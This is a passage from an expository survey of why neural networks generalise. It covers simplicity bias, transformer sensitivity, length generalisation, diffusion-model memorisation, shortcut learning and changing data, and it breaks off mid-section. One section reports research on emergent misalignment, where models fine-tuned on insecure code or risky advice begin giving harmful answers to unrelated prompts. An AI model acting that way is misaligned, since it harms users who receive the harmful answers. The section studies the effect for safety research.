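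The preference persists through training. On a modular-arithmetic task, a ReLU network fitted the training data for all three versions but generalised only on the lowest-frequency one. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured the preference in CLIP models, which match images to captions. They blended coarse or fine detail from one image into another and recorded how much the output changed. One fine-tuned model was 1.59 times as sensitive to coarse detail as to fine detail. Replacing its ReLU units with smoother ones raised the ratio to 2.42, almost entirely by lowering sensitivity to fine detail. In a larger model, the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34, though not steadily.

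Transformers contain layers of such units too. Teney and colleagues generated text from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 and found it fairly repetitive and compressible. Switching to ReLU units made the text simpler, and switching to tanh or sine units made it more complex.

### Transformers: functions that no single token controls

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. If the weights are spread over $n$ tokens, changing one token moves the average by only about $1/n$. For the final answer to depend on every token, the rest of the network has to magnify these small differences.

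The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function of $n$ bits is the number of bits that would change its output if flipped, averaged over all inputs:

$$\text{as}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\{\,i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}\big| ,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. On three bits, "first bit" and "first two bits both 1" each score 1, and the majority rule scores 1.5. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, scores 3 because every flip changes the answer. On 255 bits, majority scores about 13 and parity 255.

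*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights sharply increase the loss. In its experiments, the loss landscape became steeper with input length for parity but hardly changed for majority. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), transformers that compute highly sensitive functions also occupy only a small volume of weight space. The known limits on what transformers with ordinary attention can express do not rule out parity, so the bias against it is a preference rather than a restriction.

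Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared this theory and six others against experimental results. They trained small transformers on up to 65,536 examples of each task and tested them on new inputs of the same length. Separately, they trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. A task counted as solved if accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, reached 90%.

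| Task | Hard according to sensitivity? | Solved at training lengths | Solved at greater lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all (or any) bits 1? | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |
| Parity of a few fixed bits | no | yes | yes |
| Parity of all bits | yes | no | no |
| Binary addition | no | no | no |

The theory correctly predicted the outcome for six of the nine tasks it covers at training lengths, and for five of six at greater lengths. Each wrong prediction involved a task that the theory did not classify as hard but the transformers failed to learn. High sensitivity is therefore a good sign that a transformer will fail, but transformers can still fail on tasks with low sensitivity.

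The transformers could not fit even their training data for parity. That shows a barrier to optimisation, not a preference among perfect fits.

### Generalising to longer inputs

If a learner trains only on strings of at most 32 symbols, how it labels longer ones depends on its bias. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine positional encodings, which are ways for a transformer to represent the order of its tokens. The choice of encoding strongly affected whether the transformer succeeded on longer inputs, and different tasks needed different encodings.

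Theorists often study this with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier symbols meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can check whether a string has more $a$'s than $b$'s. Each program translates into a transformer. In 2025 Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner, which always picks the least complex transformer that fits all strings up to some length, gets every C-RASP task right at all lengths once that training length is large enough. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that this result meets Gold's standard of identification in the limit, which doesn't specify how long the training strings must be.

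They proved that for programs with two layers of counting, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program. The argument runs as follows:

1. If such an algorithm existed, we could decide whether any two programs agree on all strings by comparing them on every string up to the calculated length.
2. For any polynomial equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers.
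3. We could then decide whether the equation has a solution by comparing this program with one that accepts nothing. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

For each program size, some string length is enough to tell all the programs apart, because there are only finitely many pairs to distinguish. But that length grows faster than any computable function of program size. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, a length exponential in the program's size is enough, and in the worst case necessary. Practical training uses far shorter strings, so this result cannot explain why transformers trained on 32 bits compute majority correctly on 256.

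Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, accounted for the number of training strings as well as their length. They assumed fixed precision, no positional encoding and a guess-and-check learner. For any two such transformers, there is a length $C$ such that if they agree on all strings up to length $C$, they agree on all strings. This is because an automaton that moves through a limited number of stages, never returning to an earlier one, can track whether the two have disagreed, and a string of length $C$ is long enough to reach every stage.

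Suppose the learner fits $N$ random strings of length up to $K$ over an alphabet of $s$ symbols. With high probability, its error at any greater length is at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big],$$

where $B$ depends on the sizes of the two networks and $\text{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. With two symbols and $C = 10$, $a_C(K)$ is 0 for $K = 9$, 1/1,024 for $K = 10$, 0.59 for $K = 20$ and 0.98 for $K = 30$. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed about 600-fold, but ten more symbols save only a further 40%.

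The theorem gives enormous values of $C$ for realistic networks, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. The pattern resembles a 2021 result that Yang and colleagues recount. Language models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained to add 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

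### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, allow a more direct comparison between what an optimality guarantee predicts and what trained networks do. During training, a program adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to a training image $x_i$ and adjusts the network to minimise the squared error in recovering $x_i$ from the noisy version $y$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it towards the network's current estimate of the clean image while reducing $\sigma$ to zero.

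We can calculate the guess that minimises the loss exactly. Under squared error, the best guess is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. With $n$ training images, and leaving out a rescaling that many versions use, this gives

$$D^*(y,\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

As $\sigma$ shrinks, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. If its squared distance from $y$ is smaller than the second-nearest image's by $\Delta$, its weight is $e^{\Delta/2\sigma^2}$ times as large, and this factor grows without limit. The guess therefore becomes the nearest training image, and the picture moves to it.

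If images have one pixel and the training set contains one black image (−1) and one white image (+1), the formula reduces to $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. For $y = 0.2$, slightly lighter than mid-grey, the best guess is 0.20 when $\sigma = 1$, 0.66 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.9999 when $\sigma = 0.2$. The process ends at white, and it would never produce a grey pixel even if the training images came from a source with many greys.

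*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that Bertrand and colleagues found the same for flow matching, a closely related method, and concluded that generalisation occurs precisely when the network fails to fit the optimum. With enough images, the problem would disappear because the minimiser approaches the true distribution. But Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image has 1,024 dimensions. Trained models produce new images with far less data, so something must keep them away from the exact minimum.

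### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, calculated the best denoiser that obeys the two constraints of convolution. The formula keeps its form, but each pixel now has its own weights. Write $y_u$ for the patch of $P$ by $P$ pixels around pixel $u$. The guess for that pixel is

$$\sum_p w_p\,p_0, \qquad w_p \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y_u - p\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

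where $p$ runs over every patch of that size at every position in every training image, and $p_0$ is the patch's central pixel. Locality means that distant pixels can move towards different training images. Equivariance means that a patch can reappear anywhere in the picture. If the process converges, each pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings, so the result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

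In the simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, and the patches are three pixels wide. The possible results are the black-and-white images in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch, which allows stripes two pixels wide but not one. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size, whereas the exact minimiser could produce only the two training images.

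Kamb and Ganguli then trained two kinds of convolutional network on four image collections, including CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They started the network and the formula from the same noise and compared their images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where 1 is perfect agreement. "Exact" is the unconstrained minimiser, which only copies training images.

| Collection | ResNet: local theory | ResNet: exact | U-Net: local theory | U-Net: exact |
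|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

A ResNet is a stack of convolutions with residual connections. A U-Net shrinks the image and enlarges it again, so that each output pixel can depend on the whole input. The theory that best fit the U-Net on CelebA was a version without equivariance, in which a patch can reappear only at its original position. Faces in CelebA are aligned, which makes position informative.

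The theory also predicts characteristic mistakes. Late in the process, the patches are only a few pixels wide, so one part of a garment develops without information about the others. Both the networks and the formula produced trousers with three legs, often from the same noise.

Changing the architecture tests the formula further. Networks usually treat the area outside the image as zeros, which provides information about position near the edges. When Kamb and Ganguli made the image wrap around instead, the formula predicted texture-like patterns rather than distinct digits on MNIST, and the trained network produced them. Agreement was lower in this case, at 0.77, but the exact minimiser's was only 0.15.

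Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size at each noise level by matching the formula to the trained network, and they cannot predict it in advance. Agreement between the formula and the network also depends somewhat on how many steps the network takes to generate an image. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was 0.95 with 150 steps and 0.90 with 20, and they cannot explain why. For a U-Net with attention layers, which break locality, the formula's agreement on CIFAR-10 falls to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimiser. Attention often seems to turn the mosaic into a coherent object.

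### Is the architecture responsible for locality?

A U-Net can use the whole image at every step, so its architecture cannot fully explain why small patches describe its behaviour well. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) reports Lukoianov and colleagues' argument that this locality comes mainly from correlations in the training images rather than from the network.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, tested both explanations by training several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces. A standard network with three pooling layers, which shrink the image, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four pooling layers the network mostly copied training images, and with two it produced distorted ones. Since the data were identical, their correlations cannot account for these differences. The size of the window cannot fully explain the results either,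 because reducing the number of channels (parallel signals per layer) blurred the faces without changing the window. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the bias of its architecture matches the images it should produce.

A local architecture is poorly suited to images whose distant parts must agree. *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) describes synthetic 512 by 512 pixel images that are either mostly red or mostly blue. A two-layer convolutional denoiser did not capture this long-range correlation with the standard noise process, but it captured the correlation with a different process that suited the denoiser's short range.

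### When good images appear and when copies do

A network large enough to represent the exact minimiser can copy its training data whatever its architecture, and whether it does depends on when training stops. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

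Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images $n$. Memorisation began after roughly $300n$ steps, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. The period in which the model makes good new images therefore grows linearly with $n$, and with fewer than about 330 images there is no such period because memorisation begins before quality reaches its best level.

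Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorisation began at a time proportional to $n$ even when they used every image at every step, so larger collections don't delay copying simply because the network trains on each image less often. They attribute the delay to the shape of the exact minimiser at low noise. It has a smooth part, nearly the same for any sample of faces, and a jagged part that depends on the particular images. Networks learn the smooth part first, as in other cases of learning in stages. For a simplified network with a fixed random first layer, they proved that the two parts correspond to two separate groups of learning speeds, and that learning at the slower speeds takes time proportional to $n$ when the network has many more parameters than there are images.

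Doubling the network's width halved both times. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) also found that memorisation begins later with more data and sooner in larger models. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), larger models needed more images before they stopped memorising. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models reproduce typical training examples earlier than unusual ones, even when each appears only once in the data.

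The figure of 300 steps per image comes from one network trained with SGD. Most diffusion models use Adam, and Bonnaire and colleagues saw the same two stages with Adam on synthetic data after far fewer steps. Large commercial systems also sometimes copy their training data, since earlier studies extracted training images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E.

A theorem that the optimiser converges to the minimum of the denoising loss would therefore wrongly predict that these models copy their training images. The "exact" columns in the table measure how badly that prediction fits. The successful formula is also an optimum, but only among local and equivariant denoisers, so the architecture determines which optimum is relevant. For a U-Net, which can go beyond those constraints, the length of training also matters. Kamb and Ganguli trained their networks for 300 passes through the data in batches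 of 128, which is about 117,000 steps for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. At 300 steps per training image, copying would begin only after 15 million steps. The comparison is rough because the optimisers and networks differ, but it suggests that training of their U-Net stopped long before the exact minimum could influence its pictures.

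## When the simplest fit is the right one, and when it is not

Even if we know why a learner prefers one perfect fit to another, we still need to explain why the preferred fit should be right about new cases. The usual answer is that learners prefer simple functions and that simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the claim that simple functions generalise, although a result in statistical learning theory sounds very similar.

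### Simple classes and simple functions

The classical theorem relates training error to true error for every function in a low-capacity class. It holds for any data distribution, without assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore accept a version of Occam's razor for classes, in which anyone who wants this guarantee must use a simple class or trade some fit for simplicity.

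Explanations of why networks do well after fitting their training data perfectly usually identify a preference that selects among the perfect fits, call it a preference for simplicity, and conclude that it helps. Mikhail Belkin, for instance, proposed selecting the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, and described this as a very pure form of Occam's razor. Belkin used the idea to explain why larger networks can have lower error. A larger class includes every perfect fit in any smaller class it contains, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth. This is a good explanation of why larger networks might learn smoother functions, but it explains lower error only if smoother functions are also more accurate. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this step is an assumption, whereas the classical theory proves the corresponding step. They think the word "simplicity" hides this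 difference by making a substantive assumption about the problem look like ordinary good method.

The assumption also depends on how we write the functions down. For the linear model with two weights and the single training example (1, 2) with target 5, the smallest perfect fit has weights (1, 2) and predicts 4 for the new input (2, 1). If we measure the second input in units half as large, the training input becomes (1, 4) and the new input becomes (2, 2). The smallest perfect fit then has weights of about (0.29, 1.18) and predicts about 2.9 for the same new case. The predictions differ, so small weights cannot be a sign of the truth in both sets of units. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

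The best reply to their claim is a theorem, the compression bound that Goldblum and colleagues and Wilson use. It gives a tighter guarantee for functions with shorter descriptions, whatever the distribution. But the bound works because there are few short descriptions, so if we assigned them to a thousand intricate functions instead, those functions would get the tighter guarantee. The bound also doesn't imply that a function with a long description is inaccurate. And since it is tight only when a function with a short description fits the data, both sides need a reason to expect real problems to have solutions that are simple in the learner's description language.

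### Reasons to expect simple solutions

The simplest fit may be the right one because the world itself is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning about physics, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nothing deeper justifies this principle, but argues that we must eventually adopt some principles that explain how induction works at all. If Hume was right, any rival principle would also lack a deeper justification.

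Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but that an explanation would have to go the other way, from the simple world to the success. This objection is weaker than it looks, because something we infer from evidence can also explain that evidence. Footprints in snow are evidence that somebody walked past, and somebody walking past also explains the footprints. The bigger problem is that "the world is simple" doesn't specify which functions to expect, in which language, or where a preference for simple functions will fail.

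Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick made the idea more specific in 2017. There are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits, so for $n$ above 260, a typical one takes more bits to describe than there are atoms in the universe. Networks of practical size can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. But physicists mostly need functions with special features, such as low-degree polynomials describing interactions between neighbours. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that this explains success at image recognition, because the laws of physics may be simple while the function that maps pixels to the label "dog" is quite complicated.

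Goldblum and colleagues instead use experiments to argue that data from very different fields share a structure that makes them compressible, and that neural networks are biased towards functions with the same structure. In one test, they trained a convolutional network on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each column into one pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the network's bias towards local patterns was of no use. The network still predicted the labels well, and a compression bound on its error was close to the measured error.

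They also tested language models on number sequences, using a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the model. The sequences came from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences as their complexity rose, and large versions of the model assigned simple sequences higher probability than small versions did. Untrained copies of GPT-2 also favour repetitive strings, so the bias towards simplicity does not come only from training on text.

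These results suggest that networks' biases match the data on average, but the table experiment only tests whether a network does better than chance. A network that passes this test on airline delays has a useful bias, but another learner may have a better one.

Another answer is that simple patterns in the data come partly from the people who make datasets, who decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which images to leave out. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that these choices could create simple patterns unintentionally. A learner that can try many patterns quickly, and prefers simple ones, would then find them. Batterman and Woodward give a similar example. Image collections contain few animals that could be either a cat or a dog, so most images are far from the boundary between the two classes, though such animals are also rare in the world. This answer suits image collections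 better than text from the internet, which developers gather with much less sorting.

### What photographs have in common

Batterman and Woodward look for the match in one domain at a time, starting with photographs. In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took pictures of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and decomposed them into waves of light and dark. The power of the waves with frequency $k$, which is their average squared strength, followed

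$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta \approx 0.19,$$

where $A$ measures the overall contrast. A law of this form has no preferred scale, so zooming in or out leaves the statistics unchanged. It is also hard to disturb. When Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, $\eta$ moved only to 0.20.

Ruderman reproduced the law by imagining pieces of cardboard, each a random shade of grey, falling at random on the ground and partly covering one another. Two nearby points usually lie on the same piece and so have the same shade, but the shade changes abruptly at the edges. If the apparent sizes of the pieces follow a power law, so do the correlations between points. In a real scene, apparent size depends on how large the objects are and how far away they are.

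Batterman and Woodward conjecture that a preference for smooth functions with small weights works on images because brightness varies slowly within each object. An image is smooth if brightness changes little from one pixel to the next, whereas a classifier is smooth if its output changes little from one image to a similar one. For a linear classifier, we can connect these two kinds of smoothness. By the formula, a wave with frequency 10 has about 1/65 of the power of a wave with frequency 1, so it needs a weight about eight times as large, and a squared weight about 65 times as large, to have the same influence on the output. On photographs, a preference for small weights is therefore a preference for coarse patterns. On pure noise, which has equal power at every frequency, it would favour neither coarse nor fine patterns. The formula does not settle whether coarse patterns are the ones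 that distinguish cats from dogs.

Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found similar power laws in the standard image collections used to train networks. These laws cannot be enough for classification, because artificial data drawn from a bell curve can have the same correlations between pairs of pixels. Batterman and Woodward report that correlations among three pixels separate handwritten sevens from fours much better than correlations between two. They infer that networks succeed by finding such higher-order correlations, which is plausible, though they say some of the evidence is preliminary.

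In the experiments with random labels, networks that had generalised well on real labels failed to generalise only because the data had changed, so a preference for small weights cannot by itself explain their earlier success. Batterman and Woodward conclude that no ranking of functions by simplicity suits every domain. They say that when choosing the simplest hypothesis works, it does so because "simple" stands in for facts about the domain. Mingard and colleagues give the bias towards simple functions a central role, but they also regard it as one bias among many and note that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find.

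### Tasks that suit another bias

If the match holds only in some domains, there should be ordinary tasks on which a different bias does better. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such tasks by learning a network's activation function from data. They specified the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or periodic. An inner loop trained the network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round started with new random weights and a new split of the data.

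| Task | Standard ReLU units | Learned activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (four collections) | close to the best found | about the same accuracy |
| Predicting the class number as a quantity (same images) | lower accuracy than in classification | clear improvement |
| Classifying rows of tables (16 datasets) | generally behind decision trees | about level with trees |
| Small algorithmic tasks (22 tasks) | 19.9% average accuracy | 61.5% with one function learned on all the tasks |

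For image classification, a search for activation functions that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. A search that started from zero found wave-like functions that worked equally well, so more than one bias suits these images.

The first two rows are the most informative to compare because they use the same images. In classification, the network gives each of the ten digits its own score. In the other task, it has to output the digit's value as a single number, so its output must jump by five between a 3 and an 8 that look much alike. The simplicity bias suits classification but not this second task, so whether it suits a problem depends on the required output as well as the images.

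In tabular data, too, the right answer often changes suddenly. It can be completely different on Saturday from what it was on Friday, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. Decision trees handle this well because they split the data at particular values of one column at a time. When Teney and colleagues learned a separate activation function for each column, the networks made similar splits and sometimes did better than the trees. For some tables, however, the simpler functions of ReLU networks were already suitable. These findings are compatible with the success of Goldblum and colleagues' convolutional network, because that network only had to beat a much weaker standard.

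Teney and colleagues measured a trained network's complexity by following its output along a straight line between two training examples and adding up all the rises and falls. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that climbs to 1, drops back to 0 and climbs to 1 again scores 3. In the number-prediction task, the more accurate networks had higher scores. But on a collection of photographed house numbers, networks with equal scores differed in accuracy, so their learned functions must also have differed in some way that this measure misses. When Chang and colleagues varied the smoothness of the units in one CLIP model, their own measure of the preference for coarse detail rose by half, but an adapted version of Teney's score stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. The experiments are good evidence that a different bias helps on these tasks, but weaker evidence that greater complexity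 is the reason.

Even within image classification, no single strength of simplicity bias is always best. Among the CLIP models that Chang and colleagues fine-tuned, those with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from a different source than the training set, but those with a weaker one were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool the model.

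A practitioner does not need to know the right bias in advance. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone compared 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, the best-scoring model's error on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error, with more than 99% probability. This guarantee comes from the classical bound for finite classes and needs no assumption about simplicity, but it does not ensure that any of the models is good.

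### When more data displace a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages in which a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph both indicated the label. A ReLU network used only the digit. On test collages where only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than chance (10%). An activation function chosen for the photographs made the network use them more, but after long enough training it still relied mainly on the digits.

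In many problems the simple feature is also the less accurate one, even on the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it abandons such a feature. They compare the learner to someone who must send the training labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a predictor $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then uses it to encode the labels, which takes $\ell(p)$ bits per label on average. With $N$ examples, the total is

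$$L(p) + N\,\ell(p).$$

Let $s$ be a simple predictor that uses the shortcut and $r$ a more complex but more accurate one. The total for $r$ becomes the smaller of the two when $N$ exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{L(r) - L(s)}{\ell(s) - \ell(r)} .$$

For example, suppose the colour of a digit agrees with its label 75% of the time, while its shape always does. The sender then needs 0.81 bits per label using colour and none using shape. If shape takes 4,000 more bits to describe than colour, the learner should switch to shape at about 4,900 examples. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the sender needs only 0.47 bits per label using colour, and the learner should switch at about 8,500 examples.

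To estimate $L(p)$ for a feature, Marty and colleagues trained new networks on larger and larger samples in which only that feature was informative. They then added up the extra loss on new examples, compared with a fully trained network. If the loss is 1 bit above its final level for the first 100 examples, half a bit above for the next 200, and at its final level after that, the estimate of $L(p)$ is 200 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

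The main task was to determine whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one version, colour was the shortcut and shape was the reliable feature, as in the example. The networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful.

In another version, shape competed with a more complex cue that combined colour with a pattern in the last column of pixels. The images came from two groups of equal size, and a given colour indicated opposite labels in the two groups, so colour alone did not help predict the label. Each group had its own set of 50 patterns, and each image showed one pattern from its group's set. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then use colour to predict every label, whereas shape predicted only 85% of them. As the theory implies, the networks relied on shape at intermediate sample sizes and on the patterns at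 large ones.

Marty and colleagues repeated the experiments while varying the accuracy of the features and the number of patterns. The predicted and observed sample sizes at the switch correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it leaves out predictors that mix the competing features. All of these results come from small networks with two hidden layers, trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

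Marty and colleagues estimated how quickly a network learns each feature in separate runs, then used the estimates to predict which feature it would use when the features competed. This is stronger evidence than a measurement of complexity after training. But the measure applies to one kind of network and one way of training it. It explains the choice between colour and shape by how quickly the network learns each alone, but does not explain why shape takes longer.

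The version with patterns also shows how convergence to the truth can lead a learner to a fragile solution. As the data grow without limit, any consistent learner must approach the lowest possible error on the training distribution, which here requires using the patterns. It may then fail on images with unfamiliar patterns. With less data it would have relied on shape, which works for both groups.

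### Narrow and broad lessons from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller dataset, can leave open whether the model should learn a narrow lesson or a broad one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored", an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The examples were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "cause harm", and the model behaved as if it had learned something like the broader lesson.

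*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that produced the effect in three model families with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A misaligned model may still refuse a direct harmful request, so the fine-tuning does not simply remove its refusals.

One possible explanation is that the broad lesson is simpler because it does not have to mention a domain. This assumes that the model can represent "harm" simply and that restricting the lesson to code adds much complexity. Experts did not predict the result on these grounds. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the original finding was published considered such a result highly unexpected. Without measuring the simplicity of both lessons, anyone who gives this explanation is inferring that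 the broad lesson is simpler from the fact that the model learned it.

A very small change to a model can produce emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions that researchers did this with a single rank-1 adapter, which alters a weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The result limits how complex the broad change can be, but it doesn't show that the broad change is simpler than a narrow one, which might fit into an equally small adapter.

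Marty and colleagues' formula suggests why more data of the same kind might not help. If the narrow and broad lessons predict the fine-tuning examples equally well, $\ell$ is the same for both, and the formula favours the simpler lesson however many examples there are. To change the outcome, a developer would have to add examples that one lesson predicts better than the other, such as good answers to questions outside the domain.

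Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs that would teach a model the narrow task without making it so broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. A few runs produced better-behaved models than others despite lower training loss, but the differences were small and shrank as the evaluations grew larger. Across most of the models and datasets they tried, models that fit the narrow data better were also more misaligned elsewhere. The narrow solution therefore seems hard to reach by accident. But the researchers searched with only one model and one dataset, varied only the learning rate, and did not measure the complexity of either solution.

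The broad lesson also affects answers unevenly, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 across questions (higher is safer). Zhang and colleagues partly predicted these differences from the model's internal activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. A regression on these activations accounted for 20–50% of the variation in later scores on questions left out of the fit. But the activations show how the model represents a question, not how simple a lesson is. The regression also needs the later scores for other questions, so it helps predict where misalignment will appear in a model that already has it.

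One of their comparisons is hard to explain by a preference for a simple harmful lesson. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, although good chemistry answers presumably contain no harmful lesson to generalise. Another possible cause, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, is that training on new data partly overwrites what a model learned from earlier safety training.

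## What can be guaranteed when the data keep changing

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that the distribution that produces the examples, or at least the rule that labels them, stays fixed. Weather, markets and consumers' tastes change. Theorists can still prove guarantees for such data, but these guarantees either compare the learner with a weaker standard than the truth or ensure low error only if the changes are slow, rare or regular.

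### Where the guarantees need a fixed source

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a predictor's error on a sample is likely to stray from its expected value. If the examples are independent but come from different distributions, the inequality still holds, but the expected value is an average over all those distributions. A predictor with a true error of 2% during the first half of the sample and 30% during the second has an expected sample error of 16%, and the inequality doesn't limit its error on future examples. Uniform convergence doesn't limit future error either, for any predictor in the class.

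Nearest-neighbour voting is universally consistent for i.i.d. data because the neighbours' labels come from the same rule as the new case. If the rule changes, the vote keeps giving the old answer until there are about as many new examples as old ones.

Reichenbach's straight rule requires the data to have a limiting frequency. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) describes a sequence that has none. It alternates between two values in blocks, each about twice as long as everything before it, so the share of each value eventually keeps swinging between a quarter and three quarters. Gold's and Kelly's theorems allow the data to arrive in almost any order, but require a single language or theory to remain true throughout.

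Bayesian mixtures depend less on the data staying stable, since a hypothesis can describe a change, as hypothesis B did by switching from ones to zeros after a hundred steps. But they still converge only if the true pattern of change is among their hypotheses.

### Shift, drift and feedback

The simplest change is a single shift, in which a learner trains on examples from $D$ and then faces cases from another distribution $D'$. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$ between the two. A mistake is an event, so

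$$L_{D'}(h) \le L_D(h) + \delta \quad \text{for every predictor } h.$$

The allowance $\delta$ is the same for every predictor, so the bound gives no reason to prefer one that the shift will affect less. We also can't determine $\delta$ from examples drawn from $D$ alone.

If unlabelled cases from $D'$ are available, engineers can reweight the training data to resemble them. Suppose 20% of the training photographs show night scenes, but 80% of the new ones do. Giving each night photograph a weight of 4 and each daytime photograph a weight of 1/4 corrects the proportions. This works only if the correct label for a given photograph has stayed the same.

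Under gradual drift, the source changes a little at every step, so there is no final distribution to adapt to. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, the data also depend on what the program does, so it can go permanently wrong even if the world never changes.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose a learner estimates a quantity by averaging the last $w$ observations. The quantity drifts by 0.0005 per step, and each observation has random noise with standard deviation 0.5. The noise in the average has standard deviation $0.5/\sqrt{w}$. The observations are on average about $w/2$ steps old, so the average lags behind the current value by about $0.0005\,w/2$. The table shows the sum of these two errors.

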